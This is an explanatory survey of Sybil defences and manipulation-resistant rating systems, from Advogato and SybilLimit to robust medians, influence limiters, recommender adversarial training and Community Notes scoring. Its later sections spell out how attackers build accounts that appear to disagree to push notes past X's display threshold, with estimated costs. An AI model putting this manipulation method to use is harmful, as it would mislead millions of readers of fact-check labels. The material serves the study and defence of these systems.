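Advogato, a website for free-software developers that Levien launched in November 1999, used a maximum-flow calculation to decide who could post. Members certified one another, and the site gave each account a capacity based on its distance from the seed: 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two links away, 50 at three links, and less beyond. Each accepted account used up one unit and could pass on the rest. The site computed the maximum flow and accepted every account that received a unit.

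An honest member with capacity *c* who certifies a fake can therefore let in at most *c* − 1 fakes, and the total is at most the sum of *c* − 1 over all deceived members. A member three links from the seed can let in 49 fakes, and one next to the seed can let in 199. The guarantee is useful only if few members near the seed are careless. In *A comparison of two trust metrics*, Ruderman (2004) found that 288 members had given the highest certificate to an account called "rms", which falsely claimed to belong to Richard Stallman, a leader of the free-software movement. Levien reported very little spam or abuse on a site with more than 1,000 active members, but called this evidence anecdotal.

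Ruderman also found that an attacker can raise capacities during the attack. Suppose the attacker deceives one member with capacity 400 and 400 distant members with capacity 1. The formula suggests a limit of 399 fakes. But if the first member certifies a fake, that fake can certify the other 400 members, which brings them closer to the seed and raises their capacity to 25 each. The limit is then 400 × 24 + 399, or 9,999. This is an upper bound, because most of that trust would have to reach the 400 members through other honest members, and Advogato's seed supplied only 800 units. A commenter on the blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* objected that the argument depends on one interpretation of the attack model.

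Advogato's operator could see every certificate. In a network without an operator, participants must decide for themselves whom to accept. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues describe two protocols for this, SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit. Both start from a network of real-world trust between people, and each participant needs to know only their own neighbours.

The protocols rely on random routes. An ordinary random walk chooses each step afresh, but for a random route, each participant randomly fixes in advance which outgoing link follows each incoming one, with a different outgoing link for each. Two routes that cross a link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. However many fake accounts start routes behind one attack edge, the routes that cross it differ afterward only in how many steps they have left. If routes have length *l*, fewer than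 *l* different ones can come out of that edge.

In SybilGuard, each participant sends out a route of about √*n* log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of honest participants, and registers a cryptographic key with everyone along it. One participant accepts another if their routes meet and the other's key is registered at the meeting point. Two honest routes of this length very probably meet, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. Each attack edge lets in at most about √*n* log *n* fakes, or nearly 2,000 in a simulated network of a million people. Above roughly 15,000 attack edges, there is no limit because too many honest routes enter the fake region.

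SybilLimit replaces the long route with many short ones and compares only the last link of each. If honest participants have *m* links among themselves, each participant runs *r* routes of *w* steps, with *r* proportional to √*m* and *w* to log *n*. One attack edge gives the attacker up to *w* final links in each of *r* rounds, or *rw* in total. The person checking has *r* final links, spread evenly over 2*m* possibilities because each link has two directions. The expected number of matches is therefore *r* × *rw*/(2*m*). Since *r*² is proportional to *m*, this number grows only in proportion to *w*, and so to log *n*. SybilLimit also caps how many newcomers a participant can admit through any one final link, which limits the damage from routes that entered the attacker's part of the network.

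In the same simulated network, about 10 fakes got in per attack edge, and the limit held up to about 100,000 attack edges. An attacker would need nearly 100,000 links to honest people before the fakes outnumbered them, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. Tran, Li and colleagues tightened the limit for small attacks in *Improving Social-Network-based Sybil-resilient Node Admission Control*, so that it grows with the logarithm of the number of attack edges instead of the size of the network.

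Both of Yu and colleagues' protocols assume that the honest network is "fast mixing", meaning that a random walk of about log *n* steps could end almost anywhere, regardless of where it started. They found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications, even though these networks contain distinct communities.

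### Counting votes instead of accounts

Ten fake votes per attack edge could still decide a close contest. SumUp, which Tran and colleagues designed for sites such as the news site Digg, aims to allow only one. Because only a small fraction of users vote on any item, a site using SumUp can set capacities for each item that let through little more than the number of votes those users cast.

SumUp sends the votes on an item along trust links between users to a trusted "collector". If every link could carry only one vote, a collector with ten links could never receive more than ten votes. SumUp therefore raises the capacity of links near the collector by handing out tickets, roughly as many as the expected number of honest votes. The collector divides the tickets among its neighbours, and each neighbour keeps one and divides the rest among accounts further out. A link's capacity is one plus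 the number of tickets sent along it, so links beyond the point where the tickets run out carry one vote each.

With *C* tickets, *n* users and attack edges placed at random, the expected number of fake votes SumUp accepts per attack edge is 1 plus a term of order (*C*/*n*) log *C*, which is tiny when few people vote. On networks from YouTube and Flickr, the average stayed close to 1 even when a tenth of honest users voted. SumUp collected more than 90 per cent of honest votes when under 1 per cent of users voted. SybilLimit, used for the same task on the YouTube network, let through about 30 fake votes per attack edge. Because SumUp's limit of about one fake vote applies to each attack edge rather than each person, somebody with 20 honest friends can gain votes by opening fake accounts and linking some of those friends to them.

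The limit fails if the attacker gets close to the collector. In a test where one of the collector's four links was an attack edge, the attacker cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. SumUp responds by penalising every link on the path a bad vote took. After the collector reported the first bad votes, the attacker's limit fell to 97, and after 12 rounds SumUp had removed 90 per cent of the attack edges. It restores removed links slowly, in case some were honest.

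Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on Digg's voting records, with the site's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector. For about 800 of 137,480 popular articles, SumUp collected less than half of the votes. They examined 30 of these articles by hand and found no obvious sign of an attack in 15. In most of the suspicious cases, the uncollected votes came from outside the well-connected part of the network, mostly from accounts with no followers. Such accounts include many honest newcomers as well as fakes. The most convincing cases were five articles where one voter was linked to about 30 others with similar names, all created on the day the article appeared.

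### Stopping the walk early

SybilRank ranks accounts by how likely they are to be fake, so that a site's staff know which to inspect first. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues introduced it in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* for operators who can see the whole friendship network and have a few trusted accounts to use as seeds. The seeds start with all the trust, and in each round every account divides its trust equally among its friends. After about log *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of accounts, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends and sorts the accounts by the result.

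If the rounds continued indefinitely, every account, including the fakes, would end up with the same trust per friend. Stopping early works because trust spreads slowly across a small number of attack edges. Suppose honest accounts have a million friendships and fakes have 10,000, counting each friendship from both sides, and 100 attack edges connect the two groups. Once trust has spread evenly among honest users, about 0.01 per cent of it leaks to the fakes in each round. After ten rounds, the fakes hold about 0.1 per cent of all trust but have about 1 per cent of the friendships. Their trust per friend is therefore about a tenth of an honest account's, so they rank at the bottom of the list.

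If the honest region is fast mixing and the attack edges are placed at random, at most O(log *n*) fakes per attack edge rank above honest users. But *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) notes that attackers can instead seek the links that gain them the most trust in the first round.

At Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, about 90 per cent of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension, according to Cao and colleagues. When staff followed up users' reports instead, only about 5 per cent of the accounts they inspected were fake, so SybilRank made inspection about 18 times as productive. These figures do not measure how many other fakes SybilRank ranked among honest users. The system was also affordable to run, since it could process 160 million accounts in 33 hours on 11 ordinary rented machines, as *Social networking holds the key to preventing dangerous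 Sybil attacks* reports.

### Payments as capacity

Friendship is easy to offer, whereas a completed sale involves money. Bazaar (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) links any two accounts in an online market that have traded successfully, and the link's capacity is the total value of those trades. When someone wants to buy a £300 camera, Bazaar computes the maximum flow between buyer and seller and approves the sale only if the flow is at least £300. It then reserves £300 of capacity along the paths it used. If the buyer is satisfied, Bazaar restores that capacity and adds a new link worth £300. If the buyer reports fraud, Bazaar permanently removes the reserved capacity.

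In Bazaar, sellers who trade among themselves don't increase the capacity of their links to anyone else. However many accounts they open, they can steal at most the total value of their successful trades with honest people. In tests on records from a real market, Bazaar seldom blocked honest users. It needs enough past trades to connect most buyers and sellers, and trades with new sellers need some other protection, such as holding the payment until the goods arrive. It also depends on honest complaints, because a buyer's false fraud report removes link capacity that an honest seller relied on, though it also uses up capacity on the buyer's own links.

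### Whether fake accounts cluster

These limits offer little protection if attack edges are easy to get. Systems that rely on random walks also need honest users to form one well-connected region, or they will reject honest people along with the fakes. *An analysis of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath and colleagues, 2010) examined this second assumption by comparing several of these systems. According to the summary in *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017), it found that they all work by detecting local communities. Whatever the details of the computation, they favour accounts in the close-knit group around the trusted starting point.

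As under TrustRank, isolated honest groups therefore score like fake accounts. Viswanath and colleagues found that networks with pronounced communities are more vulnerable, and that attackers do better if they aim their links at the trusted account's community. This is broadly compatible with Yu and colleagues' measurements, because their guarantee leaves out a small fraction of honest participants, and a network can mix quickly overall while a few groups remain almost cut off.

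Evidence from Renren, a Chinese social network, casts doubt on the assumption that attack edges are scarce. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied about 650,000 Sybil accounts, including more than 100,000 caught by detectors built in collaboration with the company. Most were isolated from one another and had many links to honest users. Accounts with no visible ties to each other still acted together, so searching for lockstep behaviour could find groups that the friendship network did not show.

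SybilRank misses such accounts because an account's trust per friend after each round is exactly the average of its friends' trust per friend in the round before. A fake whose friends are all honest therefore scores like an honest account. Limiting the number of fakes per attack edge does not help either. If each of the 650,000 accounts had 20 honest friends, there would be 13 million attack edges, and a limit of ten fakes per edge would allow 130 million fakes.

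The Renren sample contains only detected accounts, and most fakes on a social network need real friends to advertise to. Accounts that exist only to add votes have less reason to make friends, so they may cluster more, as some on Digg did. But they could make friends if a defence required it. *Íntegro* (2017), which presents a rival to SybilRank, notes that attackers can befriend large numbers of real users through simple social engineering.

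Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to accept a fake's request and lets less trust pass through their links. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. Precision cannot exceed 100 per cent, so in parts of that comparison at most about a tenth of the accounts SybilRank flagged can have been fake. SybilRank's earlier 90 per cent therefore does not apply to every sample or every part of its ranking. SybilEdge, Breuer and Eilat's (2020) system at Facebook, uses the attack edges themselves as evidence by examining whom a new user sends friend requests to and how those people respond. Given one fake and one real newcomer, it ranked the fake as more suspicious over 90 per cent of the time, even when they had sent only a few requests.

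### Trust from one person's point of view

Much of this criticism applies to systems that must classify every account as real or fake. In a 2013 review, Alvisi and colleagues argued for the more modest goal of giving each honest user a reliable list of accounts near them in the network. A defence that detects the community around a trusted account is well suited to this goal. It may leave out honest strangers in distant communities, but it doesn't label them fake, and the user loses little if those strangers' votes don't affect what the user sees.

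SumUp can work this way, with each reader as the collector for their own ranking. An attacker who gains a position next to one reader in the trust network can distort that reader's ranking, but has to repeat the work for each additional reader. If the whole site shares one collector, a single well-placed attack edge distorts everyone's ranking. The extra computing is manageable, since SumUp took about 5 milliseconds to gather 1,000 votes for one collector on the YouTube network.

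Personal trust still depends on honest neighbours. If fake accounts have befriended a reader directly, as they did with many people on Renren, the reader's list will include them until the reader reports their votes. Readers with few links also get short lists.

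## Scoring rules that limit what each rater can change

Some fake accounts will get past any trust calculation, and their ratings will count toward the same score as everyone else's. Robust aggregation limits how far those ratings can move the score.

### Medians and trimmed means

The item in the earlier example has 60 fives, 30 fours and 10 threes, which average 4.5. Twenty one-star fakes cut the mean to 470/120, or 3.92. The median, the middle rating when all are sorted, starts at 5 and stays there through the nineteenth fake, because 60 of the 119 ratings are fives. The twentieth fake lowers it to 4.5 and the next to 4, where it remains until there are 80 fakes. The attacker needs 101 fakes, one more than the number of honest ratings, to bring the median down to 1.

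Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data an attacker must control to move the result any distance. On a scale without limits, a single extreme value can move the mean that far, so the mean of *n* ratings has a breakdown point of 1/*n*, or practically zero. The median has a breakdown point of one half. A star scale limits how wrong any one rating can be, but every fake one-star rating still lowers the mean a little.

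A high breakdown point does not guarantee a steady score. If an item has 51 fives and 49 fours, three fake one-star ratings lower its median from 5 to 4. The median is also too coarse for ranking, since thousands of products in a shop may have a median of 5.

As a compromise, the trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the ratings at each end and averages the rest. Its breakdown point equals that share. With a 20 per cent trim, the example item starts at 4.67. After the twenty fakes arrive, the rule drops the lowest 24 of the 120 ratings, which include every fake, and the highest 24, which are all honest fives. The score falls by 0.25 to 4.42, compared with a fall of 0.58 for the plain mean. It falls even though no fake is left in the calculation, because some low honest ratings that would have been discarded are now included in the average.

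These rules don't protect an item with few honest ratings. If two people have rated it 5, three fake one-star ratings form a majority and lower the median to 1. On sites with far more items than users can review, some items have no honest ratings at all, and Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that a single malicious voter can then set the median. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on Tournesol, the video-rating platform, that no algorithm can protect against a majority of malicious sources. A robust rule therefore needs a separate limit on the number of fake accounts or the weight they carry.

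Trust-weighted voting provides such a limit by giving each rating *x* a weight *w* equal to its author's trust. The weighted mean is Σ*wx*/Σ*w*. If the twenty fakes have a combined trust of 2 and the hundred honest raters have 1 each, the mean falls only to 452/102, or 4.43. A weighted median puts half the total weight on each side, so an attacker needs half of the trust among an item's raters to control the result, however many accounts share that trust. Tournesol also halves the weight of judgements that users keep private, because outsiders can't check them for signs of manipulation.

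### A median with a default

Even with weighting, a few attackers with a little trust can manipulate an obscure item's score if nobody else rates it. Allouah and colleagues introduced the quadratically regularised median, which addresses this by starting every item at a default score and moving it only as far as the weight of the ratings justifies. Tournesol's scoring software, Solidago, uses an adapted version.

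An ordinary median is the value *z* that makes the sum of the distances |*z* − *x*ᵤ| to all ratings as small as possible. One can picture each rater pulling the score towards his or her own rating with the same force, however far away it is. The regularised version adds a spring that pulls the score back to the default. If all scores are measured from that default, the rule picks the *z* that minimises

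*z*²/(2*L*) + Σ *w*ᵤ|*z* − *x*ᵤ|

where *L* sets how weak the spring is. At the minimum the forces balance. Unless some ratings are exactly equal to *z*, this gives *z* = *L*(*W*₊ − *W*₋), where *W*₊ is the total weight of the raters above *z* and *W*₋ that of the raters below it. A rater of weight *w* can therefore move the score by at most *Lw*, and *F* raters of weight 1 by at most *FL*. Allouah and colleagues prove that neither the mean nor the ordinary median has a limit of this kind.

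Suppose the default is 3 stars, *L* is 0.1 and every rater has weight 1. Two honest five-star ratings raise a new item's score to 3.2, and three fake one-star ratings then lower it to 2.9. The table compares the four rules.

| Rule | 100 honest ratings | After 20 fakes | Two honest fives | After three fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.50 | 3.92 | 5.00 | 2.60 |
| Median | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
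| Trimmed mean (20%) | 4.67 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 2.33 |
| Regularised median | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2.90 |

The regularised median protects the obscure item far better than the other rules do. On the well-known item it does worse than the ordinary median, because the spring and the fakes pull in the same direction. The first ten fakes each lower the score by 0.1, the most the bound allows, for a total of one star. The thirty honest fours then keep the score at 4 until there are more than 70 fakes. A larger *L* would weaken the spring and make the rule behave more like a median, but it would also let each rater change the score of an item with few ratings by more.

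Allouah and colleagues offer another way to use the extra information when there are many ratings. Their rule moves any rating beyond a certain distance from the regularised median to that distance, then averages all the ratings. The distance grows with the number of raters until the rule changes no ratings and returns the plain mean. On a five-star scale with *L* = 0.1, this takes 160 raters, at which point one person can move the mean by only 0.025 of a star.

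Tournesol uses *L* = 0.1 on a scale where about 90% of users' scores lie within 1 unit of the middle. It then converts the result to a displayed score between −100 and 100. In this step, one fully trusted user can move a video that nobody else has judged by at most 0.1, or about 10 displayed points. A dishonest seed that passes the maximum of 4 units of trust to fake accounts controls 5 units in total, which raises the limit to 0.5, or about 45 points. Tournesol's small votes for untrusted accounts would add to that. The bound is therefore most useful when several honest people have also judged the video. By September 2024, users had made over 190,000 comparisons among some 35,000 videos, so the average video appeared in about eleven comparisons.

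Solidago also replaces the median with a regularised 20th percentile. Hoang and colleagues chose this to favour videos that nearly everyone considers good over those that half the users love and the other half dislike. A 20th percentile has a fifth of the weight below it and four-fifths above, so each unit of weight below pulls on the score four times as hard as a unit above. Attackers therefore need less trust to demote a video than to promote it.

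In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a small *L* kept the scores positively correlated with the items' true quality even when many users were untrustworthy. A larger *L* gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy. Every seed in the simulations was honest, so the results do not cover an attacker who controls one.

### Earning influence by predicting well

All the rules so far limit a rating's effect without considering whether the rater's previous ratings were useful. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the influence limiter, a method that takes the usefulness of those ratings into account. Resnick and Sami had introduced it a year earlier.

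The limiter works for one target reader at a time, or for a group of readers who all see the same recommendations. As each rating of an item arrives, the system records how much it changes the prediction of the target's opinion. If the target later rates the item, the system calculates whether each change made the prediction better or worse and credits or debits the rater accordingly. On the next item, it shrinks the effect of the rater's rating so that it can do no more harm than the rater's accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance, *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and *c* is the total damage allowed from all of them.

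Suppose the error in a prediction runs from 0 to 1, with *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000. A new account can worsen its first prediction by at most 0.001. If its rating helps instead, the account earns very little credit, because the system used only a tiny part of the rating. If the account always earns as much as it could have lost, its limit doubles with each rating, to 0.002, then 0.004, and passes 1 after ten good ratings. From then on, the system uses its ratings in full.

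An attacker can also earn credit by rating honestly for months and then use it for one false rating, but that rating can do at most 0.001 more damage than the earlier ratings did good. A thousand such accounts can therefore cause a net loss of at most 1, whatever share of the raters are honest. The limiter also gives anyone who wants influence a reason to rate honestly, because accurate ratings are the only way to gain influence.

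The guarantee has gaps, which Resnick and Sami partly acknowledge. It covers only the immediate change in a prediction, so an attacker who knows the algorithm could submit ratings that distort how the system interprets later ones. It also measures damage as prediction error, which may have little to do with the actual harm. An account that correctly praised a hundred useful add-ons could use the resulting credit to endorse one that steals passwords, and the total error would stay within the limit.

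### How much honest information the limit discards

While a new rater is earning influence, the system ignores most of what they contribute. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost from each honest rater grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*/*c*. The doubling example shows why this loss grows so slowly. To withstand a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, the system must start each account at a thousandth of the previous allowance, but an ideal rater then needs only twenty good ratings instead of ten.

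Their 2008 companion paper proved that this loss of information is unavoidable. Any system that keeps the damage from *n* fake accounts below *c* must, in the worst case, discard information from every honest rater in proportion to log(*n*/*c*). The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. If a random guess is right half the time, about one in a thousand such accounts will be right ten times in a row, and about one in a million twenty times in a row. When an attacker has enough accounts, a short record of success therefore can't distinguish an expert from a lucky fake, and the system has to limit the influence of both until their records are longer.

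If an attacker can create unlimited fake accounts, no record is long enough, and a robust system must discard everything honest raters contribute, which makes its recommendations useless. The analysis of the median reached a similar conclusion, but this result covers every possible way of combining ratings into recommendations. Even weak versions of the registration barriers described earlier are therefore worth having, because reducing the number of accounts an attacker can create directly shortens the wait for honest newcomers.

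### Training recommenders to withstand fake profiles

The influence limiter requires a measure of how far each rating moved a prediction. Many recommenders are trained on everyone's behaviour at once, so isolating one person's effect would mean retraining the model without that person. Even without an added defence, some recommenders are easier to manipulate than others. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found that the common nearest-neighbour methods, which rely on users with similar histories, can be highly susceptible, while two classes of algorithm that they call linear and asymptotically linear are relatively robust.

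Robust fitting reduces the weight of suspicious data while the model is learning. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) cites GraphRfi, which builds a fraud detector into the recommender and gives less influence to users who look fake. In the earlier matrix factorisation example, the fake rating's squared error was 49 times that of an honest one. If the detector gives the fake account a weight of 0.1, the ratio falls to about 5. But the detector can make mistakes, so a genuine user with unusual tastes may also lose influence.

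Adversarial training doesn't need to identify anyone. Fake profiles do their damage by shifting the lists of numbers that represent users and items. The defence therefore trains the model to predict well even when the lists are slightly wrong. If Θ stands for all the lists and ℒ(Θ) for the prediction error, training minimises

ℒ(Θ) + λℒ(Θ + Δ)

where Δ is the change of at most size ε that increases the error the most, and λ sets how much this worst case counts. At each step, the computer finds the most harmful small change to the current lists and then adjusts the lists to do better both with and without it. This tends to give the items a user really likes a clear lead over the others, so that a small shift does not change their order.

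Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, argue that ε should differ between users, because a change that does little harm to one user's recommendations can ruin another's. PamaCF, their version of adversarial training, allows larger changes for users whose lists contain larger numbers. They compared it with GraphRfi and with APR, an earlier version that uses the same ε for everyone. The table gives their results for matrix factorisation on Gowalla, a dataset of places people visited. Accuracy is the share of a user's later choices that appeared in the top 20 recommendations. The attack, Rev, optimised its fake profiles without access to the recommender's inner workings. Attack success is the share of users who had the promoted item in their top 50, excluding real users who had already chosen it.

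| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.35% | 10.70% | 0.246% |
| GraphRfi | 10.43% | 10.50% | 0.206% |
| APR | 13.06% | 13.13% | 0.261% |
| PamaCF | 13.48% | 13.61% | 0.079% |

PamaCF cut the attack's success by about two-thirds and made the recommendations more accurate. The improvement in accuracy is surprising because adversarial training in image recognition usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the improvement should occur in a simplified system with one item, and they observed it on all three of their datasets. APR improved accuracy just as clearly but gave no protection against this attack, although it cut the success of another attack on the same data from 0.201 to 0.034 per cent. Better recommendations therefore do not show that a defence is working. The promoted items were so unpopular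 that they were in nobody's top 50 before the attack, and results may differ for items that already have an audience.

A later test by other researchers, reported in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), found much smaller benefits. The paper's attack borrows the defenders' idea by designing fake profiles against the worst case among many slightly different versions of a substitute model, which makes the profiles more likely to work on the real one. On MovieLens 1M, with fake users equal to 1 per cent of the total, PamaCF reduced how often promoted items appeared in users' top-ten recommendations by 3 to 19 per cent, depending on the attack and the recommender. The reduction was 2 to 15 per cent for APT, a defence described in *Robust Recommender System* (2023) that adds its own artificial users to the training data.

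Those percentages probably understate how well the defences work, because the comparison does not include how often the promoted items would have appeared without an attack. If they were already in many lists, the defences may have removed a larger share of the attackers' gains. Even so, adversarial training offers no equivalent of the bound *FL* for a full-sized recommender. The operator has only test results, which cover only the attacks that somebody has tried.

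### New raters and minority views

Limiting what any one person can change also restricts honest people, especially newcomers. With a default of 3 and *L* = 0.1, an excellent new product needs twenty unanimous five-star ratings from fully trusted users to reach 5. Under the influence limiter, a person has to rate items repeatedly before their ratings count in full, but many visitors rate two or three things and never return. This delay raises professional attackers' costs, but it burdens casual honest raters more, because firms that sell endorsements build up accounts as part of their business.

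People with unusual needs can lose influence permanently. Suppose 90 users give an app five stars, and ten blind users give it one star because it doesn't work with their screen readers. The mean is 4.6, but the median and the 20 per cent trimmed mean are both 5, as if the ten had never rated it. A scoring rule that uses only the numbers can't distinguish these ratings from ten fakes. GraphRfi's results suggest that fraud detectors have a similar problem, since Zhang and colleagues attribute its loss of accuracy to confusion between genuine and fake users.

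Allouah and colleagues prove that their full voting method can recover a ranking that all voters share, if enough people vote and the items they choose overlap. They conjecture that no rule that limits each voter's effect can recover a ranking that only a majority shares.

Some of the loss depends on whose reactions the system tests ratings against. If the influence limiter calculates a separate limit for each reader, the ten blind users can earn influence over what other blind people see, because their ratings predict those readers' reactions well. If it uses one limit for the whole site, their ratings usually look like errors, and they lose their influence. Separate limits need more data, however, because each reader has to rate enough items to show whose judgement is useful to them.

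## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging scores an item by the support it gets from people who usually disagree with one another, so fifty fans with the same outlook can count for less than ten people from opposing camps. Robust averages, by contrast, treat all five-star ratings alike, whoever gives them.

The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if it gets support from people "who have tended to disagree in their past ratings", as Twitter put it in 2022. Meta now uses the same kind of algorithm.

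### How the score separates quality from viewpoint

The software turns the three ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0 and fits a model to them. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, write the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u* as

*r̂*ᵤₙ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

The global mean μ is the typical rating across the system. The user intercept *i*ᵤ accounts for how generous or harsh the user is. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ accounts for shared viewpoint, where *f*ᵤ is the user's position on a single axis and *f*ₙ is the note's. The product is positive when the user and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept *i*ₙ is the support that these terms don't explain, and X displays the note if *i*ₙ exceeds 0.40.

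This is the matrix factorisation that recommender systems use for collaborative filtering, but X uses it to produce one score for everybody instead of a prediction for each person. Nobody specifies what the axis means. The software chooses all the numbers to minimise the squared errors plus a penalty of λᵢ times the square of each intercept and λ_f times the square of each factor.

The effect appears in a small example with the raters' numbers held fixed. Both μ and every *i*ᵤ are 0.17, as Selvam and colleagues assume. A "helpful" rating then leaves 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 to be fitted with the note's own numbers. The illustrative values of λᵢ and λ_f are 0.15 and 0.03.

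Suppose ten people rate a note helpful, five at −0.5 on the axis and five at 0.5. Any *f*ₙ other than zero would worsen the overall fit, so the software sets *f*ₙ to zero and minimises (0.66 − *i*ₙ)² + 0.15*i*ₙ². That gives *i*ₙ = 0.66/1.15, or about 0.57, and X displays the note.

Fifty people, all at 0.5, rate another note helpful. The software now minimises (0.66 − *i*ₙ − 0.5*f*ₙ)² + 0.15*i*ₙ² + 0.03*f*ₙ², which gives *f*ₙ = 0.69 and *i*ₙ = 0.275. Shared viewpoint explains more than half of the support, and the note stays hidden. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of supporters, so *i*ₙ would also be 0.275 with 5,000 supporters at the same position.

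X's production software applies the same penalty to every note, based on the average number of ratings per note, and this makes it harder for notes with few ratings to pass. With an average of 69, the ten raters' note would score only 0.32, and a balanced group would need 16 people to pass. But no number of like-minded supporters at 0.5 would get the other note past 0.29.

Under this model, like-minded fake accounts do almost nothing to help a note pass, but fake accounts that appear to be opponents help a lot. If two accounts at −0.5 also rate the fifty supporters' note helpful, its intercept rises from 0.275 to 0.406 and it passes. Under the production penalty, three such accounts would be enough.

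### Accounts that only appear to disagree

Selvam and colleagues examined how an attacker could obtain such accounts. They assume the attacker controls several accounts, can rate any note, and can see everything X publishes, including the scoring code and, after 48 hours, every rating. The attacker can therefore run the model and estimate where each account and note lies on the axis.

An account's position depends entirely on its past ratings. An attacker's accounts first rate ordinary notes as people with different viewpoints would, so the model places them at different points along the axis. They then all rate the target note helpful, and the model counts their support as agreement between people with different viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus". The delay in publishing ratings gives little protection, because a small model could estimate a new note's position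 from its wording. In a simulation, 100 accounts that each rated 100 randomly chosen notes ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4 along the axis.

The researchers used X's public data up to January 2025, which included 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. X was displaying 7.9 per cent of these notes and had rejected 4.0 per cent as not helpful, while the rest had no verdict. For notes less than two weeks old, whose status could still change, the researchers estimated how many added ratings would push the intercept over 0.40. They repeatedly added the single rating that raised the intercept most, refitting the note each time. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten added ratings.

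| Intercept before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main finding is that up to 10.7 per cent of lower-quality notes could pass with fewer than ten added ratings if the added accounts could fall anywhere in the range of real users. Within the range the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure was 7.0 per cent. The paper classes a note as "lower-quality" if its intercept is below the median, which can be true of an accurate note that one side dislikes as well as a false one. The study therefore doesn't show how many false notes an attacker could get displayed. With the same method, a handful of ratings could also push many displayed notes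 back below the threshold.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that a ten-rating attack costs $30.50, with $3 per account for a month's phone service and 5 cents per rating. This leaves out the ratings that establish each account's viewpoint. At 5 cents each, a hundred of these for each of ten accounts would add $50, unless the attacker automated them. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old, so an attacker has to plan ahead or buy old accounts. Even so, it costs little to manipulate a label that millions of people may see.

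### How a "not helpful" rating can raise a note

When the raters' numbers are fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line. Each rater is a point, plotted with their position on the horizontal axis and their rating, adjusted for the two averages, on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is *f*ₙ, and its height at position zero is *i*ₙ.

If the fifty supporters at 0.5 from the earlier example are joined by one person at 1 who rates the note "not helpful", the right-hand end of the line drops. The fifty hold the line almost in place at 0.5, so it pivots there and the intercept, its height at zero, rises from 0.275 to 0.344. A "helpful" rating from the same person would raise it only to 0.291. The rejection raises it more because it comes from someone further out on the supporters' own side, which makes their support look less partisan.

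The effect occurs only when the supporters are tightly clustered and a new rater is further out in the same direction. Selvam and colleagues expect that "not helpful" will rarely be an attacker's best choice, but X can't assume that every account in a promotion attack will praise the target.

### What X added, and what the study leaves out

Selvam and colleagues attacked the core model without X's other protections. X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously correlated, and can discard those ratings or recalculate the scores without them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the axis. Under the last rule, the attacker in the worked case would need four opposing accounts instead of two, but accounts prepared for this attack already appear on both sides. Looking for correlated raters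 is more useful, particularly if an attacker reuses the same accounts on many notes.

The researchers also developed population sample filtering, a protection that X deployed before they published. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X solicited from contributors. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not display the note. An attacker can send every account to the target but cannot choose which ones X will ask. If X asked 1 per cent of contributors, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample, which would raise the phone bill from $30 to $3,000. The paper gives this reasoning but does not report a test of the deployed filter. As described, the filter can stop notes from being displayed but doesn't protect displayed notes from hostile ratings.

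Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam was an intern there. They were therefore able to deploy a fix, but their affiliation is also a reason to want an independent test of the complete system. The estimate could err in either direction, because a displayed note attracts new ratings that may reverse a forged result, and an attacker who chose ratings more cleverly might need fewer of them.

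Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point to a related weakness in the model, which gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. They propose a quality-sensitive alternative intended to resist manipulation and work with fewer ratings.

Real people can also coordinate. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note had gained display status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost it about 24 hours later. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that subscribers caused the change, but proof of personhood would not have stopped them from trying.

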